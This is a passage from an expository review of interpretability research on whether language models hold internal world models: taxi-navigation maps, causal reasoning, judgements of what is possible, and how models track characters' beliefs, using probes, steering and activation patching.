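In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the random-walk model, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, and found a good internal map. They computed a difference-of-means direction for each intersection, using the average over all intersections as the baseline. To read the model's position, they found the intersection whose average activation was closest to the current activation. At layer 18, this method identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy on new rides.

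Vafa and colleagues had already shown that a probe could read the taxi's current intersection from the model 99% of the time. Beckmann and colleagues added evidence that the model uses this information. They took rides in which the taxi was one move from its goal, subtracted the direction for its current intersection, and added the direction for another intersection that was also one move from the goal but required a different turn. In a sample of 200 cases, the model chose the correct turn for the new position 93% of the time. It chose that turn 8% of the time when they added the direction for a random intersection, and never without an edit.

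Beckmann and colleagues tested for streets in two ways. In the first, they inserted the direction for one intersection, gave the model a move, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. For 76.6% of the 8,934 streets tested, it was the correct next intersection out of 4,516 candidates. In the second, they trained a linear probe for each compass direction to predict where a move that way would lead. The probes were right 89.2% of the time for intersections they had not trained on. Beckmann and colleagues consider the probes more reliable, because in a smaller model the first test's scores fell late in training while the probes' kept rising. But a probe can get some answers from the layout alone, by learning roughly how far a move north shifts the position and choosing the nearest intersection. The first test doesn't fit anything to the streets, so its result is harder to attribute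 to the layout alone.

The intersection directions also encode the street layout. A linear probe on them predicted latitude and longitude with an $R^2$ of 0.988, although no coordinates appear in the training data. A network with random parameters scored about 0.5, presumably because counting moves north and south from a known origin gives a rough position. The researchers did not test whether the model uses these coordinates.

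The model tracks its position mostly by updating an earlier estimate instead of retracing the whole ride. When Beckmann and colleagues erased the position information from all earlier tokens, their accuracy in reading the current intersection fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. When they kept that information for the last six moves, accuracy was 91.7%. Erasing the identity of the earlier moves made almost no difference.

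Choosing a turn involves two more mechanisms. The direction for the current intersection raises the scores of legal moves and lowers those of illegal ones. A separate goal compass favours moves towards the destination. To find it, the researchers sorted rides into 16 groups by the bearing of the goal. If $\theta_b$ is the bearing for group $b$ and $\mu_b$ is the group's average activation, two weighted sums of these averages define a plane:

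$$p = \sum_b \mu_b\cos\theta_b, \qquad q = \sum_b \mu_b\sin\theta_b$$

The angle of an activation in this plane gives the bearing of the goal with a median error of 18 degrees. When the researchers set the compass to a chosen bearing, the taxi headed that way over the next 12 moves, again with a median error of 18 degrees. When they removed the compass, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of rides that reached a distant goal fell from 94% to 23%.

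Beckmann and colleagues argue that a map with this structure, which the model also uses, meets two conditions philosophers have proposed for representing a world.

### From a weak signal to a wrong turn

The map has to share space with everything else in the model. Most of the variation among the 4,516 intersection directions lies in 244 dimensions, so the directions overlap heavily, and the average angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour is only 48 degrees. If we group intersections by their legal moves, 91% have directions closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. Beckmann and colleagues call this pattern affordance packing. It makes many errors harmless, because a model that confuses two intersections with the same exits will still choose a legal turn.

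The pattern doesn't protect the model from larger errors. Let $w$ be the strength of the signal for the true intersection. A wrong intersection whose direction has a cosine of $c$ with the true one automatically gets a score of $cw$, plus some noise $n$ from the rest of the activation. It overtakes the true intersection when

$$cw + n > w, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n > (1-c)\,w$$

In one common type of failure, the median cosine was 0.38 and the median signal strength was 244. At that strength, noise would have to exceed about 151 for an intersection with that cosine to win. At a strength of 509, the level to which the researchers later restored weak signals, noise would have to exceed about 316. Typical noise was 56 in milder cases, so noise above 316 is very unlikely, but noise above 151 is not, especially with thousands of intersections competing.

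An illegal move might then happen as follows. The taxi has made 70 moves and is still 25 moves from its goal in the west. Training rides start a median of 9 moves from their goals, so this situation was very rare in training, and the model's position signal is weak. The true intersection has exits to the north and east, but noise most strongly activates another intersection, with exits to the north and west. The compass favours west, and the active intersection marks west as legal, so the model turns west, where there is no street. A reconstruction of its map would then include a false street.

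Rides of this kind, at least 60 moves long with at least 20 to go, made up 0.1% of positions in the training data. In the rides used for reconstruction, they made up 5.4% of positions but produced 57% of the illegal moves. The researchers confirmed the explanation by repairing activations just before an illegal move. For this type of failure, clearing the noise removed 80% of the probability on illegal moves, and strengthening the true signal removed 56%. In other failures, the true intersection is sometimes still the most active, but several wrong ones together add enough support for an illegal move. Sometimes the position signal has collapsed altogether.

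### Judging a map by its routes

The model can have the right map and still fail the compression test. Beckmann and colleagues read the correct shared intersection from the model after both routes in all 146 pairs they inspected, including the 94 pairs that failed. When they kept the routes fixed and moved only the destination, the score fell from 0.98 for destinations at most four moves away to 0.17 for those more than 60 moves away. The test seems mainly to measure how easily the model gets lost on the way to a distant destination.

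Losing track of position doesn't explain all the failures. When the researchers strengthened the correct position after every move, the share of rides with no illegal moves rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, which removed about two thirds of the failures. Success with detours rose only from 63% to 72%, so most of the detour failures remained, and the compression score rose only from 0.52 to 0.69. This was a simple repair at one layer, and a better one might do more.

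The good map is also specific to the models trained on random walks. The table combines results from both analyses.

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal next turns (Vafa and colleagues) | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Compression score (Vafa and colleagues) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy (Beckmann and colleagues) | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
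| Next intersection predicted by a probe (Beckmann and colleagues) | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Error when steering the goal compass (Beckmann and colleagues) | 26° | 23° | 18° |

Vafa and colleagues' verdict holds up fairly well for the first two models, which have a working sense of direction but a poor map. The result still depends on the tool, since a trained probe read the taxi's position from the shortest-path model with 92% accuracy, compared with 54% for averaged activations. But the directions the probe found in the activations were worse for moving the taxi.

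Othello shows a similar split. Vafa and colleagues gave the compression test to two versions of Othello-GPT, and the one trained on random games scored 0.98 while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. They suggest that random data help a model to recover the structure of its world. In Othello, the effect of randomness is hard to separate from the effect of the amount of data, because Li and colleagues had 20 million random games and only about 140,000 championship games. The taxi models are a better comparison. The random-walk model has a far better map than the model trained on noisy shortest paths, even though it processed 4.7 billion tokens, counting repeated passes, and the other processed 8.4 billion. A model trained on near-shortest routes may have little need to learn the streets that those routes rarely use.

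The training objective matters too. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) found that training a model to predict several moves at once improved its compression score on the shortest-path data. Beckmann and colleagues also examined two smaller random-walk models, one of which had learned to predict its own next internal state as well as the next move. Their maps were about as good as the large model's, but one lost its position a third as often as the large model and the other a sixth as often, and both handled detours better. Both had also trained for longer, so these improvements may not be due to their size.

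A model can give bad routes because its map is wrong or because it loses its place on a good one. The difference matters a great deal for claims about what is inside the model and for fixing it. A model with the wrong streets has to learn new ones, while the random-walk model mainly needs more training on long rides far from the goal. Behaviour alone was misleading in both directions here. The shortest-path models made nearly perfect turns, but this did not show that they had a good map. The random-walk model produced many false streets, which did not show that it lacked one.

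Vafa and colleagues also gave seating puzzles to large language models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had only one solution but scored only 0.21 on compression, often accepting a new clue after one set of statements and rejecting it after an equivalent set. The researchers took this as a sign that it lacked a coherent world model. After the taxi reanalysis, we can conclude only that its answers were inconsistent, because they could not examine its activations.

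Othello-GPT and the taxi model show that training a model only to predict the next token can give it an accurate internal map that it uses, but these results don't establish how often this happens in models trained on ordinary text. The taxi model's random-walk data contain about a million tokens for every intersection in Manhattan, every move is legal, and the model has nothing else to learn. Beckmann and colleagues point out that the small models' world has a finite number of states and no uncertainty about what each move does. By contrast, a story may give a language model only one sentence about a cup on a shelf, and the next sentence may be about something else.

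## Cause, effect and what could happen

Othello moves and taxi turns are actions, so a model trained on them gets millions of examples of what each action makes possible. Ordinary writing mostly describes what happened, in whatever order the writer chose, and only sometimes explains why.

A barometer's needle drops before a storm because falling air pressure affects both. A language model might encode that people often write about low pressure causing storms. It might encode which way causation runs in a particular case, even an odd one like a story in which an enchanted barometer brings on storms. Or it might encode what would follow from an intervention, such as somebody pushing the needle down by hand. These are different abilities, and word statistics can explain the first much more easily than the other two.

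Suppose storms come on 20% of days, and the needle is low on 90% of stormy days and 10% of the rest. Then

$$P(\text{storm}\mid\text{low}) = \frac{0.18}{0.18+0.08} \approx 0.69, \qquad P(\text{storm}\mid do(\text{low})) = 0.20$$

The first figure is the share of low-needle days that are stormy. The notation $do(\text{low})$, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that somebody forces the needle down, which leaves the weather as it was. In the enchanted world, though, the second figure would also be 0.69. The daily records could show the same percentages in both worlds, so nobody could tell from the records alone which world they came from.

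### Reciting causes

Zečević and colleagues (2023) apply this limit to language models in *Causal Parrots*. They start from the premise that a model learns from passively collected data, and that such data don't determine the effects of interventions unless the learner adds assumptions about what causes what. They point out that text contains statements of causal facts, which a model can learn as correlations, like anything else people write. They conclude that language models are not causal, and conjecture that when a model answers a causal question correctly, it is reciting a causal fact from its training data.

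The premise about passive data is sound, but it isn't enough to support the conclusion. Human writing includes reports of interventions, such as drug trials, failed repairs and what happened when someone pushed a barometer's needle. A learner that generalized from these reports to a new case would be doing more than reciting, even though it had learned everything from text. The argument gives no reason to think this is impossible, so we have to test whether models do it, preferably on invented cases where relying on a familiar causal fact would give the wrong answer.

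Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, object to the training objective itself. A language model breaks up the probability of a text by word order, while a causal graph breaks up the probability of events by their direct causes, $pa(X_i)$:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}), \qquad P(X_1,\dots,X_n) = \prod_i P(X_i \mid pa(X_i))$$

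In Wu and colleagues' example, rain makes the ground wet, and the wet ground makes people walk carefully. Once we know the ground is wet, knowing that it rained doesn't help us predict how people walk, but the model still conditions on the word "rain". They say that modelling by word order cannot capture this independence. That is too strong, because the first equation holds for any distribution, including one generated by a causal graph. If rain makes no further difference, then $P(\text{careful}\mid\text{rain, wet}) = P(\text{careful}\mid\text{wet})$, and a model that predicts well will learn to ignore "rain" when it predicts "careful". They are right that the objective doesn't favour causes over other useful clues.

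*CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026) shows how this can lead a model away from causes. Arpit trained small models on samples from an artificial world with a fixed causal graph. Each variable's value depends on its direct causes, except that its sign flips at random with a probability $p$ of, for example, 0.1. Suppose a variable's causes give it the value 5 and a flip turns this into −5. If one of the variable's effects appears earlier in the text, a model can use it to detect the flip, because the effect was computed from −5. Without the effects, the best guess is $(1-2p)\times 5$, or 4. Arpit proves that the best predictor that uses such effects has a lower training loss than the best one that ignores them, but is worse at estimating the value that the causes alone would have produced. His trained models' behavior matched this result.

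So training on the next token doesn't teach a model to rely only on causes. But a model could use effects as clues and still represent them as effects, just as a doctor infers a disease from its symptoms without thinking that the symptoms cause it.

### A right answer that the model doesn't give

Few studies have looked for causal direction inside a language model, and the evidence is much thinner than for places or emotion. Ding and Zhang (2026) made the most direct attempt in *Causal Tongue-Tie*. They used CLadder, a benchmark of short stories with yes-or-no causal questions, and picked 80 questions where the evidence in the story contradicts common sense. In one story, smoking prevents lung cancer. They tested nine open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, most of them from the Qwen2.5 family.

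Ding and Zhang trained a linear probe only on questions where the story agrees with common sense. On the 80 questions where it doesn't, the probe recovered the answer the story supports with an accuracy of at least 0.969 in every model. The models' own yes-or-no answers had an accuracy of only 0.350 to 0.525. Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the right answer but rely on common sense when they respond.

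The models' scores don't fit that explanation well. The right answer to these questions always contradicts common sense, so a model that consistently followed common sense would score close to 0, and one that guessed would score about 0.5. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.500 on these questions and 0.537 on the ones where common sense is correct. Two of the nine models answered "yes" to all 80 questions. Perhaps the models were bad at questions in this format, whether or not common sense gave the right answer.

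It is also unclear what the probe detects. Ding and Zhang pair each question with one that should have the opposite answer, but they describe the second question in two ways. In one, it changes a word, such as "cause" to "prevent". In the other, it swaps the two events, so "Does smoking cause cancer?" becomes "Does cancer cause smoking?" Their appendices refer to forward and reversed questions, which fits the swap. The scores fit it too, since several models have a probe accuracy of 0.994, which is impossible with 80 questions but matches 159 out of 160. The probe's score apparently covers both questions in each pair, while the models' score covers only one.

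If the partners swap the events, the probe may never have been tested on a conflict with common sense. Even in a world where smoking prevents cancer, smoking still acts on cancer. A probe could score almost perfectly by detecting whether the usual cause comes first in the question, without any information about the story. Averaged static word vectors would fail this test because both versions contain the same words, but any model that encodes word order has the necessary information. If the partners change "cause" to "prevent" instead, even averaged vectors could probably distinguish them. Ding and Zhang concede that their label is partly confounded with the question's format.

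They ruled out some simpler problems. Probes trained on random labels averaged at most 0.692 accuracy, and probes with the layer fixed in advance still reached at least 0.919. But a probe trained on one wording of the questions averaged only 0.672 on other wordings. Transfer to CounterBench, a benchmark that uses invented words, depended on the layer. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe trained on CLadder reached 0.844 and 0.913 at layer 24 but only 0.506 and 0.606 at layer 16. So the probes don't seem to have found one general direction for causation.

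The best-controlled stories distinguish direct causes from common causes and mere correlation. They come in six kinds, with 24 items of each, and in two of the kinds only information about an intervention shows which structure is correct. On Qwen2.5-14B, the probe and the model's stated answers were both perfect for all six kinds, so there was no hidden answer to find. When the researchers left the two intervention kinds out of the probe's training data, its accuracy on one of them fell to 0.083, while the model still answered correctly.

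### Three tests of whether the model uses it

Ding and Zhang also intervened on the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They found the direction along which paired questions differ most, projected it out, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities still differed between the two questions. Across 30 pairs, the difference fell by 96%. Removing a random direction had almost no effect, and removing one built from nonsense stories lowered the difference by 32%.

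We should expect a big effect like this one, because the direction is by definition the main difference between the pairs and the model does almost no further computation after the last layer. A comparison with LEACE is more informative. LEACE erases everything a linear probe could use to read the label, but it lowered the difference by only 22%, so most of what the projection removed was probably something other than the label.

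Pushing activations along the direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points, but Ding and Zhang point out that with 80 questions they couldn't detect changes smaller than about ten points. The design was also weak because they moved the activations for every question to the same value along the direction. About half of the correct answers are "yes" and half are "no", so even a direction that fully controlled the answer would have corrected some answers and made others wrong.

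The last test used activation patching on 42 questions that the model had got wrong. The researchers replaced the model's final activation with one from a commonsense question it had answered correctly, and this corrected 24 of the 42 answers, or 57%. An activation from a random other question corrected 13. But a patch at the last layer carries over the other question's answer, whatever that question was about, so any "yes" corrects a wrong "no". The 57% may reflect only how often the borrowed answer was the opposite of the wrong one.

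Changing the format helped more than any of these interventions. When options A and B were an arrow from the cause to the effect and an arrow the other way, the model's accuracy was 0.988. The correct option seems always to have been A, but a preference for A can't be the whole explanation, since the model chose A less than 40% of the time when the options were "Yes, c causes e" and "No, c does not cause e". As with the probe, however, common sense could have helped the model choose the right arrow, even in a story where smoking is good for you.

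The study gives good reason to distrust a single yes-or-no score, but it doesn't show that models internally track causal relations that contradict common sense. A better test would reverse cause and effect, for example in a world where opening umbrellas causes rain. Researchers could then patch an earlier layer and check whether the model's answers to several different questions about that world change together.

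### Stories told backwards

Some behavioural evidence supports the idea that models can extract more causal structure from a story than their answers show. In *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) had models write roughly 2,500 short stories around known chains of causes. They then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, all now well behind the best models, whether one event in a story caused another.

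Some of the stories describe effects before their causes. In one, a charity fundraiser succeeds because of a wine tasting, which somebody had organized because of an art exhibition. GPT-4o did very well when causes came first and much worse when effects did, because it often mistook the event mentioned earlier for the cause. But some of the researchers, who read the stories without having seen the original causal chains, reconstructed 98 of 100 correctly.

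The model also did badly when a story contradicted what it had learned in training. In one story, a woman's stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which makes her unusually cheerful. A model relying on general knowledge wrongly answers that the job didn't lead to her happiness. Giving the model worked examples or asking it to reason step by step fixed neither problem.

Asking GPT-4o to write out the whole causal chain did help. When the researchers read the answers off that chain, accuracy was about as high for backward stories as for forward ones. When they gave the model both the story and the chain and asked again, the improvement for backward stories disappeared. So the model could recover the order of causes from the text, but then answered as though it hadn't. This is better evidence of a gap between information and answer than Ding and Zhang's probe, because the chain has to agree with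 the story. But it doesn't show that the model had already represented the chain when it gave its wrong answer, since it may have worked out the chain only because the researchers asked for it.

Causal relationships are harder to infer from real writing, partly because it leaves so much out. Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, collected 292 academic papers that each contain a diagram of causes and effects. They removed the diagrams and explicit references to them, then asked models to reconstruct the diagrams from the remaining text. The average diagram has 25 factors and 37 arrows. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had an average F1 score of 0.535 out of 1. F1 combines how much of a model's diagram is valid with how much of the original it recovers.

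For arrows, Claude's precision was 0.853 and its recall was 0.305, so the links it proposed were mostly reasonable, but it missed most of the ones in the diagram. We would expect lower precision from a model that confuses causes with effects. Some of the missing links may be impossible to recover, since about 12% of the factors never appear in the text. But Saklad and colleagues report that performance remained poor when they supplied the list of factors, so identifying the right factors wasn't the only problem.

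### Causes in attention, states in programs

Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, which looks a little like causes acting on effects. Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, turn the resemblance into an equation. In a simple causal model, each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus an independent input of its own. Writing the weights as a matrix $G$ and the inputs as $U$,

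$$X = GX + U, \qquad\text{so}\qquad X = (I-G)^{-1}U$$

An attention head computes $Z = AV$, where $A$ contains the attention weights and $V$ the numbers that each token contributes. Rohekar and colleagues match $V$ with $U$ and $Z$ with $X$. They divide each row of $A$ by its diagonal entry, the weight a token puts on itself, and set the result equal to $(I-G)^{-1}$.

Here is how this would work for the rainy street, with invented weights. At "wet", a head puts a weight of 1/3 on "rain" and 2/3 on "wet" itself. At "careful", it puts 0.125 on "rain", 0.25 on "wet" and 0.625 on itself. Dividing each row by its last number gives

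$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0.5 & 1 & 0\\ 0.2 & 0.4 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The total influence of "rain" on "careful" is 0.2, which equals the influence that passes through "wet" (0.5 × 0.4). The graph therefore has no direct arrow from "rain" to "careful". In practice, Rohekar and colleagues find the arrows by testing statistically which tokens are independent of each other once other tokens are known.

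They tried the method on models trained on real games of Othello and chess, using random legal games as test data. The models were more likely to choose a legal move when the tests gave a confident graph. In one Othello game, the graph correctly shows that white's second move, the fourth of the game, depended on the first two moves. It trapped a disc that the first move had turned black, using the white disc placed by the second. But the link between confident graphs and legal moves is only a correlation, which is much weaker evidence than the edits to Othello-GPT's internal board, which changed the model's moves as the rules predict.

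The equation also fits games better than language. A model can attend only to earlier tokens, so every arrow the method draws points forward in the text. This suits games, where earlier moves affect later ones. But in "The glass broke because Tom dropped it" the effect comes first, and the method could only draw an arrow from the breaking to the dropping. The equation also requires independent inputs, but Rohekar and colleagues apply it at the last layer, after earlier layers have mixed information between tokens. They acknowledge that attention captures only associations and that inferring causes from it takes further assumptions. Associations are the lowest rung of what Pearl calls the ladder of causation, below interventions and counterfactuals.

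Programs are a better place to look for a representation of what an action does, because each instruction changes the state in a fixed way. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a model on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each training example contains some starting and finishing grids followed by the program, but never the grids in between. As training went on, a probe could read these intermediate states from the model's activations more and more accurately.

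A probe could in principle find the list of instructions in the activations and run the program itself. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the instructions meant, so that "turn left" might mean "turn right", and trained new probes on the same activations to predict the resulting states. A probe that ran the program itself should have learned the altered meanings about as easily as the real ones, but the new probes did worse. This suggests that the model had computed at least part of each state under the real meanings. Because the test changes the probe's task but not the model's activations, it doesn't show that the model uses the states to write its programs. The robot's world is also as small and regular as the taxi's, so the result is little evidence about how models handle cases like umbrellas and rain.

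### Unlikely, impossible and inconceivable

Knowing how the world works also means knowing what couldn't happen in it. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, wrote 70 sets of event descriptions that differ only in how they end. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable and with fire impossible. Chilling it with yesterday is inconceivable, because it makes no sense in any imaginable world. The 149 people who sorted the descriptions readily distinguished impossible events from inconceivable ones, although people in a separate experiment rated both as having almost no chance of happening.

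A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, so the simplest test is whether these probabilities follow the categories. They did for GPT-2 and Llama 3 models on these 70 sets. A strong baseline that wasn't a neural network failed to separate the categories, which suggests that simple counts of word sequences are not enough to tell them apart.

Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, got a very different result by testing sentences in which the impossible word was more closely related to the context than the possible one. They compared "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer", which is odd but possible, with the same sentence ending in "brake", which is impossible but related to "car". On 154 English pairs like this one, and 57 in Mandarin, every model they tested in this comparison gave the impossible sentence the higher probability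 at least half the time. Larger size and further training didn't help. In the Pythia family, no model, up to the largest at 12 billion parameters, rose above chance at any point in training.

Word association has the same effect here as in static embeddings. The probability a model gives a sentence depends both on how likely the event is and on which words people tend to use together, and training rewards the model for getting the combination right. The model could represent the two separately inside and mix them only in its output, so the result doesn't show that it represents brakes as able to write parking tickets.

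Lepori, Hu and colleagues looked for such a representation in *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025). They computed a difference-of-means direction for each pair of categories, using the activations at the final full stop of Hu and colleagues' sentences. They then tested the directions on sentences from other studies, including the parking-ticket set, whose impossible endings they counted as inconceivable.

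In models with at least two billion parameters, the directions matched or beat sentence probability for every testable pair of categories, even on deliberately misleading sentence pairs. Some of those pairs contain the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Averaged word vectors are identical for those two sentences, so these models must represent something about who did what to whom. Smaller models did worse. As models got bigger, and over the course of training, the inconceivable sentences separated from the rest first and the improbable from the impossible last, a distinction children also find hard.

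The directions also predict where people disagree. Lepori and colleagues used each sentence's position along three of them to predict how many people would call the event it described possible. The table gives some of their examples for Gemma-2-9B.

| Someone is about to… | People who said "possible" | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
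| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The direction between impossible and inconceivable is less convincing than the others. In the examples Hu and colleagues give, the impossible sentences end with physical things, such as a freezer, fire or a leaf, and the inconceivable ones end with non-physical things, such as a sigh, yesterday or a number. A direction that encoded only whether the last noun names a physical object would separate them well, and static embeddings may well encode this. None of the other sets of sentences contains both categories, so Lepori and colleagues could not test this direction on new material. They found that it correlates with how easily people can picture a sentence and whether it mentions physical objects. They suggest that imagination may help people tell the impossible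 from the inconceivable, but a direction for concrete nouns would show the same correlations.

Lepori and colleagues report some preliminary success in steering what models write with these directions, so the directions may be more than a by-product. This doesn't establish why the model puts an event in one category or another. Baking a cake inside a freezer is impossible because freezers are cold, but a model could learn to class it as impossible without connecting it to temperature. One test would be to tell the model that somebody has rewired the freezer to heat up to 180 degrees, and see whether the model's representation of the sentence moves towards the possible category.

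## Other people's beliefs, viewpoints and relations

A character in a story can be wrong about what has happened. Psychologists use false-belief tasks to test whether children understand this, and researchers have adapted many of these tasks for language models. In one story from BigToM, a collection made for testing language models, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. While she is busy, a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. If Noor sees the swap, she believes that the pitcher contains almond milk. If she misses it, she wrongly believes that the pitcher still contains oat milk.

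Word association helps little here, because both versions of the story mention both kinds of milk and differ only in whether Noor sees her coworker. To answer correctly, a model has to combine what happened with what Noor saw. Psychologists call the ability to reason about other people's mental states "theory of mind".

### Reading and changing Noor's belief

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for representations of these beliefs in Mistral-7B-Instruct. They gave the model a story followed by a statement about it, and trained linear probes on the output of each attention head at the last token. Some probes predicted whether the statement was true, and others predicted whether the story's character would think it was true.

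| Statement | True? | Noor's view if she saw the swap | Noor's view if she missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pitcher contains almond milk | yes | true | false |
| The pitcher contains oat milk | no | false | true |

Many attention heads in all but the earliest layers accurately predicted whether the statement was true. Most heads predicted the character's view no better than chance, but a small group in the middle layers predicted it with over 80% accuracy.

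That figure is more informative than it looks. Let $r$ be +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and let $v$ be +1 if Noor saw the swap and −1 if she missed it. Her view of the statement, $b$, is then

$$b = r \times v$$

Linear probes for black and white discs in Othello failed because of this same kind of product. A linear probe that could read only $r$ and $v$ would get at most three of the four cases right, or 75%. Averaged static word vectors have the same limit, because they only add words together. The best heads therefore seem to contain the combination itself, although their scores are somewhat inflated because they were picked from about a thousand heads.

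To test whether the model uses this information, Zhu and colleagues steered the most accurate heads along the direction for "the character believes this, and it is false". They then asked the model what the character believed and counted how often it answered correctly for each version of a story, and for both versions.

| | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
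| Mistral-7B | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| with a random direction | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| with the belief direction | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| with a random direction | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| with the belief direction | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.38 |

Without steering, Mistral usually answered with what was actually true, regardless of what the character had seen. Steering nearly doubled the share of stories for which it answered both versions correctly, so its answers depended more on what the character had seen.

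The result for DeepSeek, another open model, is much weaker. Steering raised its accuracy on false beliefs from 0.47 to 0.74, but it got both versions of a story right hardly more often than before, and slightly less often than when steered in a random direction. The share of stories where it got exactly one version right rose from 46% to 61%, as we would expect if steering mostly pushed it towards the outdated answer regardless of what the character saw. A high score on false beliefs alone can therefore be misleading.

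*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) extended the probing to models that differed in size and training. Beliefs were easier to read from larger models and from fine-tuned ones. Larger models also have longer activations, which give a probe more chances to fit noise, but control tasks indicated that this did not fully explain the result. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could make the beliefs harder to read. An earlier version of the work, *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (Bortoletto, 2024), found that even prompt changes that should have helped could affect the probes. It also improved models' answers by steering the models without training a probe.

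### How a model looks up what somebody believes

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) went further in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* and traced the steps a model takes to reach its answer, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In their stories, which are simpler than Noor's, two people each fill one container. A version set in Noor's café would read: "Noor fills an opaque pitcher with oat milk. Then Ben fills an opaque cup with coffee. What does Ben believe the cup contains?"

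The model gives each character, container and drink a marker for its order of appearance, so Noor is the first character and Ben the second. At the word "coffee", the model binds Ben, the cup and the coffee together by storing the markers for the second character and the second container alongside the marker for the second drink.

The model then finds the answer in roughly the way that a cloakroom finds a coat. An attendant tears a numbered ticket in two, pins one half to the coat and gives the owner the other. Similarly, the model keeps one copy of the markers at the drink and, when the question mentions Ben and the cup, carries another copy to the last token of the prompt. An attention head matches the two copies and brings back what the model stored at the drink. Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. The match happens in the formula for attention weights:

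$$\text{weight of token } s \text{ at token } t \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(\frac{(W_Q r_t)\cdot(W_K r_s)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $r_t$ is the residual stream at the last token, $r_s$ is the residual stream at an earlier token such as "coffee", and $d$ is the number of entries in each of the vectors being compared. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ convert the two copies into vectors that point in similar directions when the markers match, which gives the earlier token a large weight.

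The model first uses the markers for Ben and the cup to retrieve the marker for "second drink", then uses that marker to retrieve the word "coffee".

The best evidence for this account is a patch whose predicted result matches neither story's answer. In a second story, Ben comes first and fills his cup with tea, and Noor then fills her pitcher with juice, so the answer to the question about Ben's cup is "tea". The researchers copied the activation at the last token from a story like this into the original. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", so the activation already contained the word. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 produced the equivalent of "oat milk". That drink isn't in the second story, so the patch can't have carried it over. The activation must have contained something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story.

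Other patches tested the earlier steps. Each used 80 pairs of stories that the model had answered correctly.

| Activations replaced | Layers where it worked | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Characters and containers, with the drinks held fixed | 20–34 | switches to the other drink |
| Characters and containers, with the drinks free to change | none | little change |
| Drinks | 33–38 | switches to the other drink |
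| Last token | 34–52 | switches to the drink in the other position |
| Last token | after 56 | switches to the drink from the second story |

The second row is a check. If the drinks are free to change, the new markers reach both halves of the ticket, so the halves still match and the answer should stay the same. For the patch on the drinks, the researchers used a story with the same two sentences in the opposite order. "Coffee" kept its meaning but received the markers for first place, and the model's answer changed accordingly.

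In the stories so far, no character can see another, so the right answer to what Noor believes is in Ben's cup is "unknown". Prakash and colleagues then added sentences about who can observe whom. They took a story in which a character cannot observe the other and replaced the activations for those sentences with ones from a story in which she can. The answer changed from "unknown" to the drink only when they did this between layers 10 and 23. Replacing the activations for the question and answer tokens instead worked only after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither replacement worked alone, but the two together did.

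A pair of matching labels would explain this gap. By layer 24, the model has left one label at the sentence about who sees whom and carried the other to the question, so a patch that replaces only one leaves them mismatched. It's less clear what the model retrieves when the labels match. When the researchers blocked attention between sentences, the results suggested that the model retrieves the marker for the person being watched, but they describe this as speculation.

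The evidence for this mechanism is unusually good, but it covers less than the paper's title suggests. The main stories contain no false beliefs. Nobody changes what somebody else has poured, so each character is either right about a container or has no belief about it. The prompt also states that a character forms a belief only by acting or observing. The experiments therefore show how the model binds facts to people and applies a rule about who has access to those facts. A false-belief task also requires the model to keep an outdated fact separate from the current one.

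Prakash and colleagues repeated some of the tests on BigToM, whose stories include real false beliefs. In Noor's story, patching the last token changed the model's answer from "almond milk" to "oat milk" between layers 33 and 51, close to the range in the simpler stories. They call this evidence preliminary. The model also stored the markers in different parts of its activation space for the two sets of stories, so the procedure seems to carry over, but a direction found in one set may not work in the other. On the simple stories, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B showed the same patterns as the main model, but with three characters, none of the three models could consistently handle statements about who sees whom.

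### Keeping a belief apart from the facts

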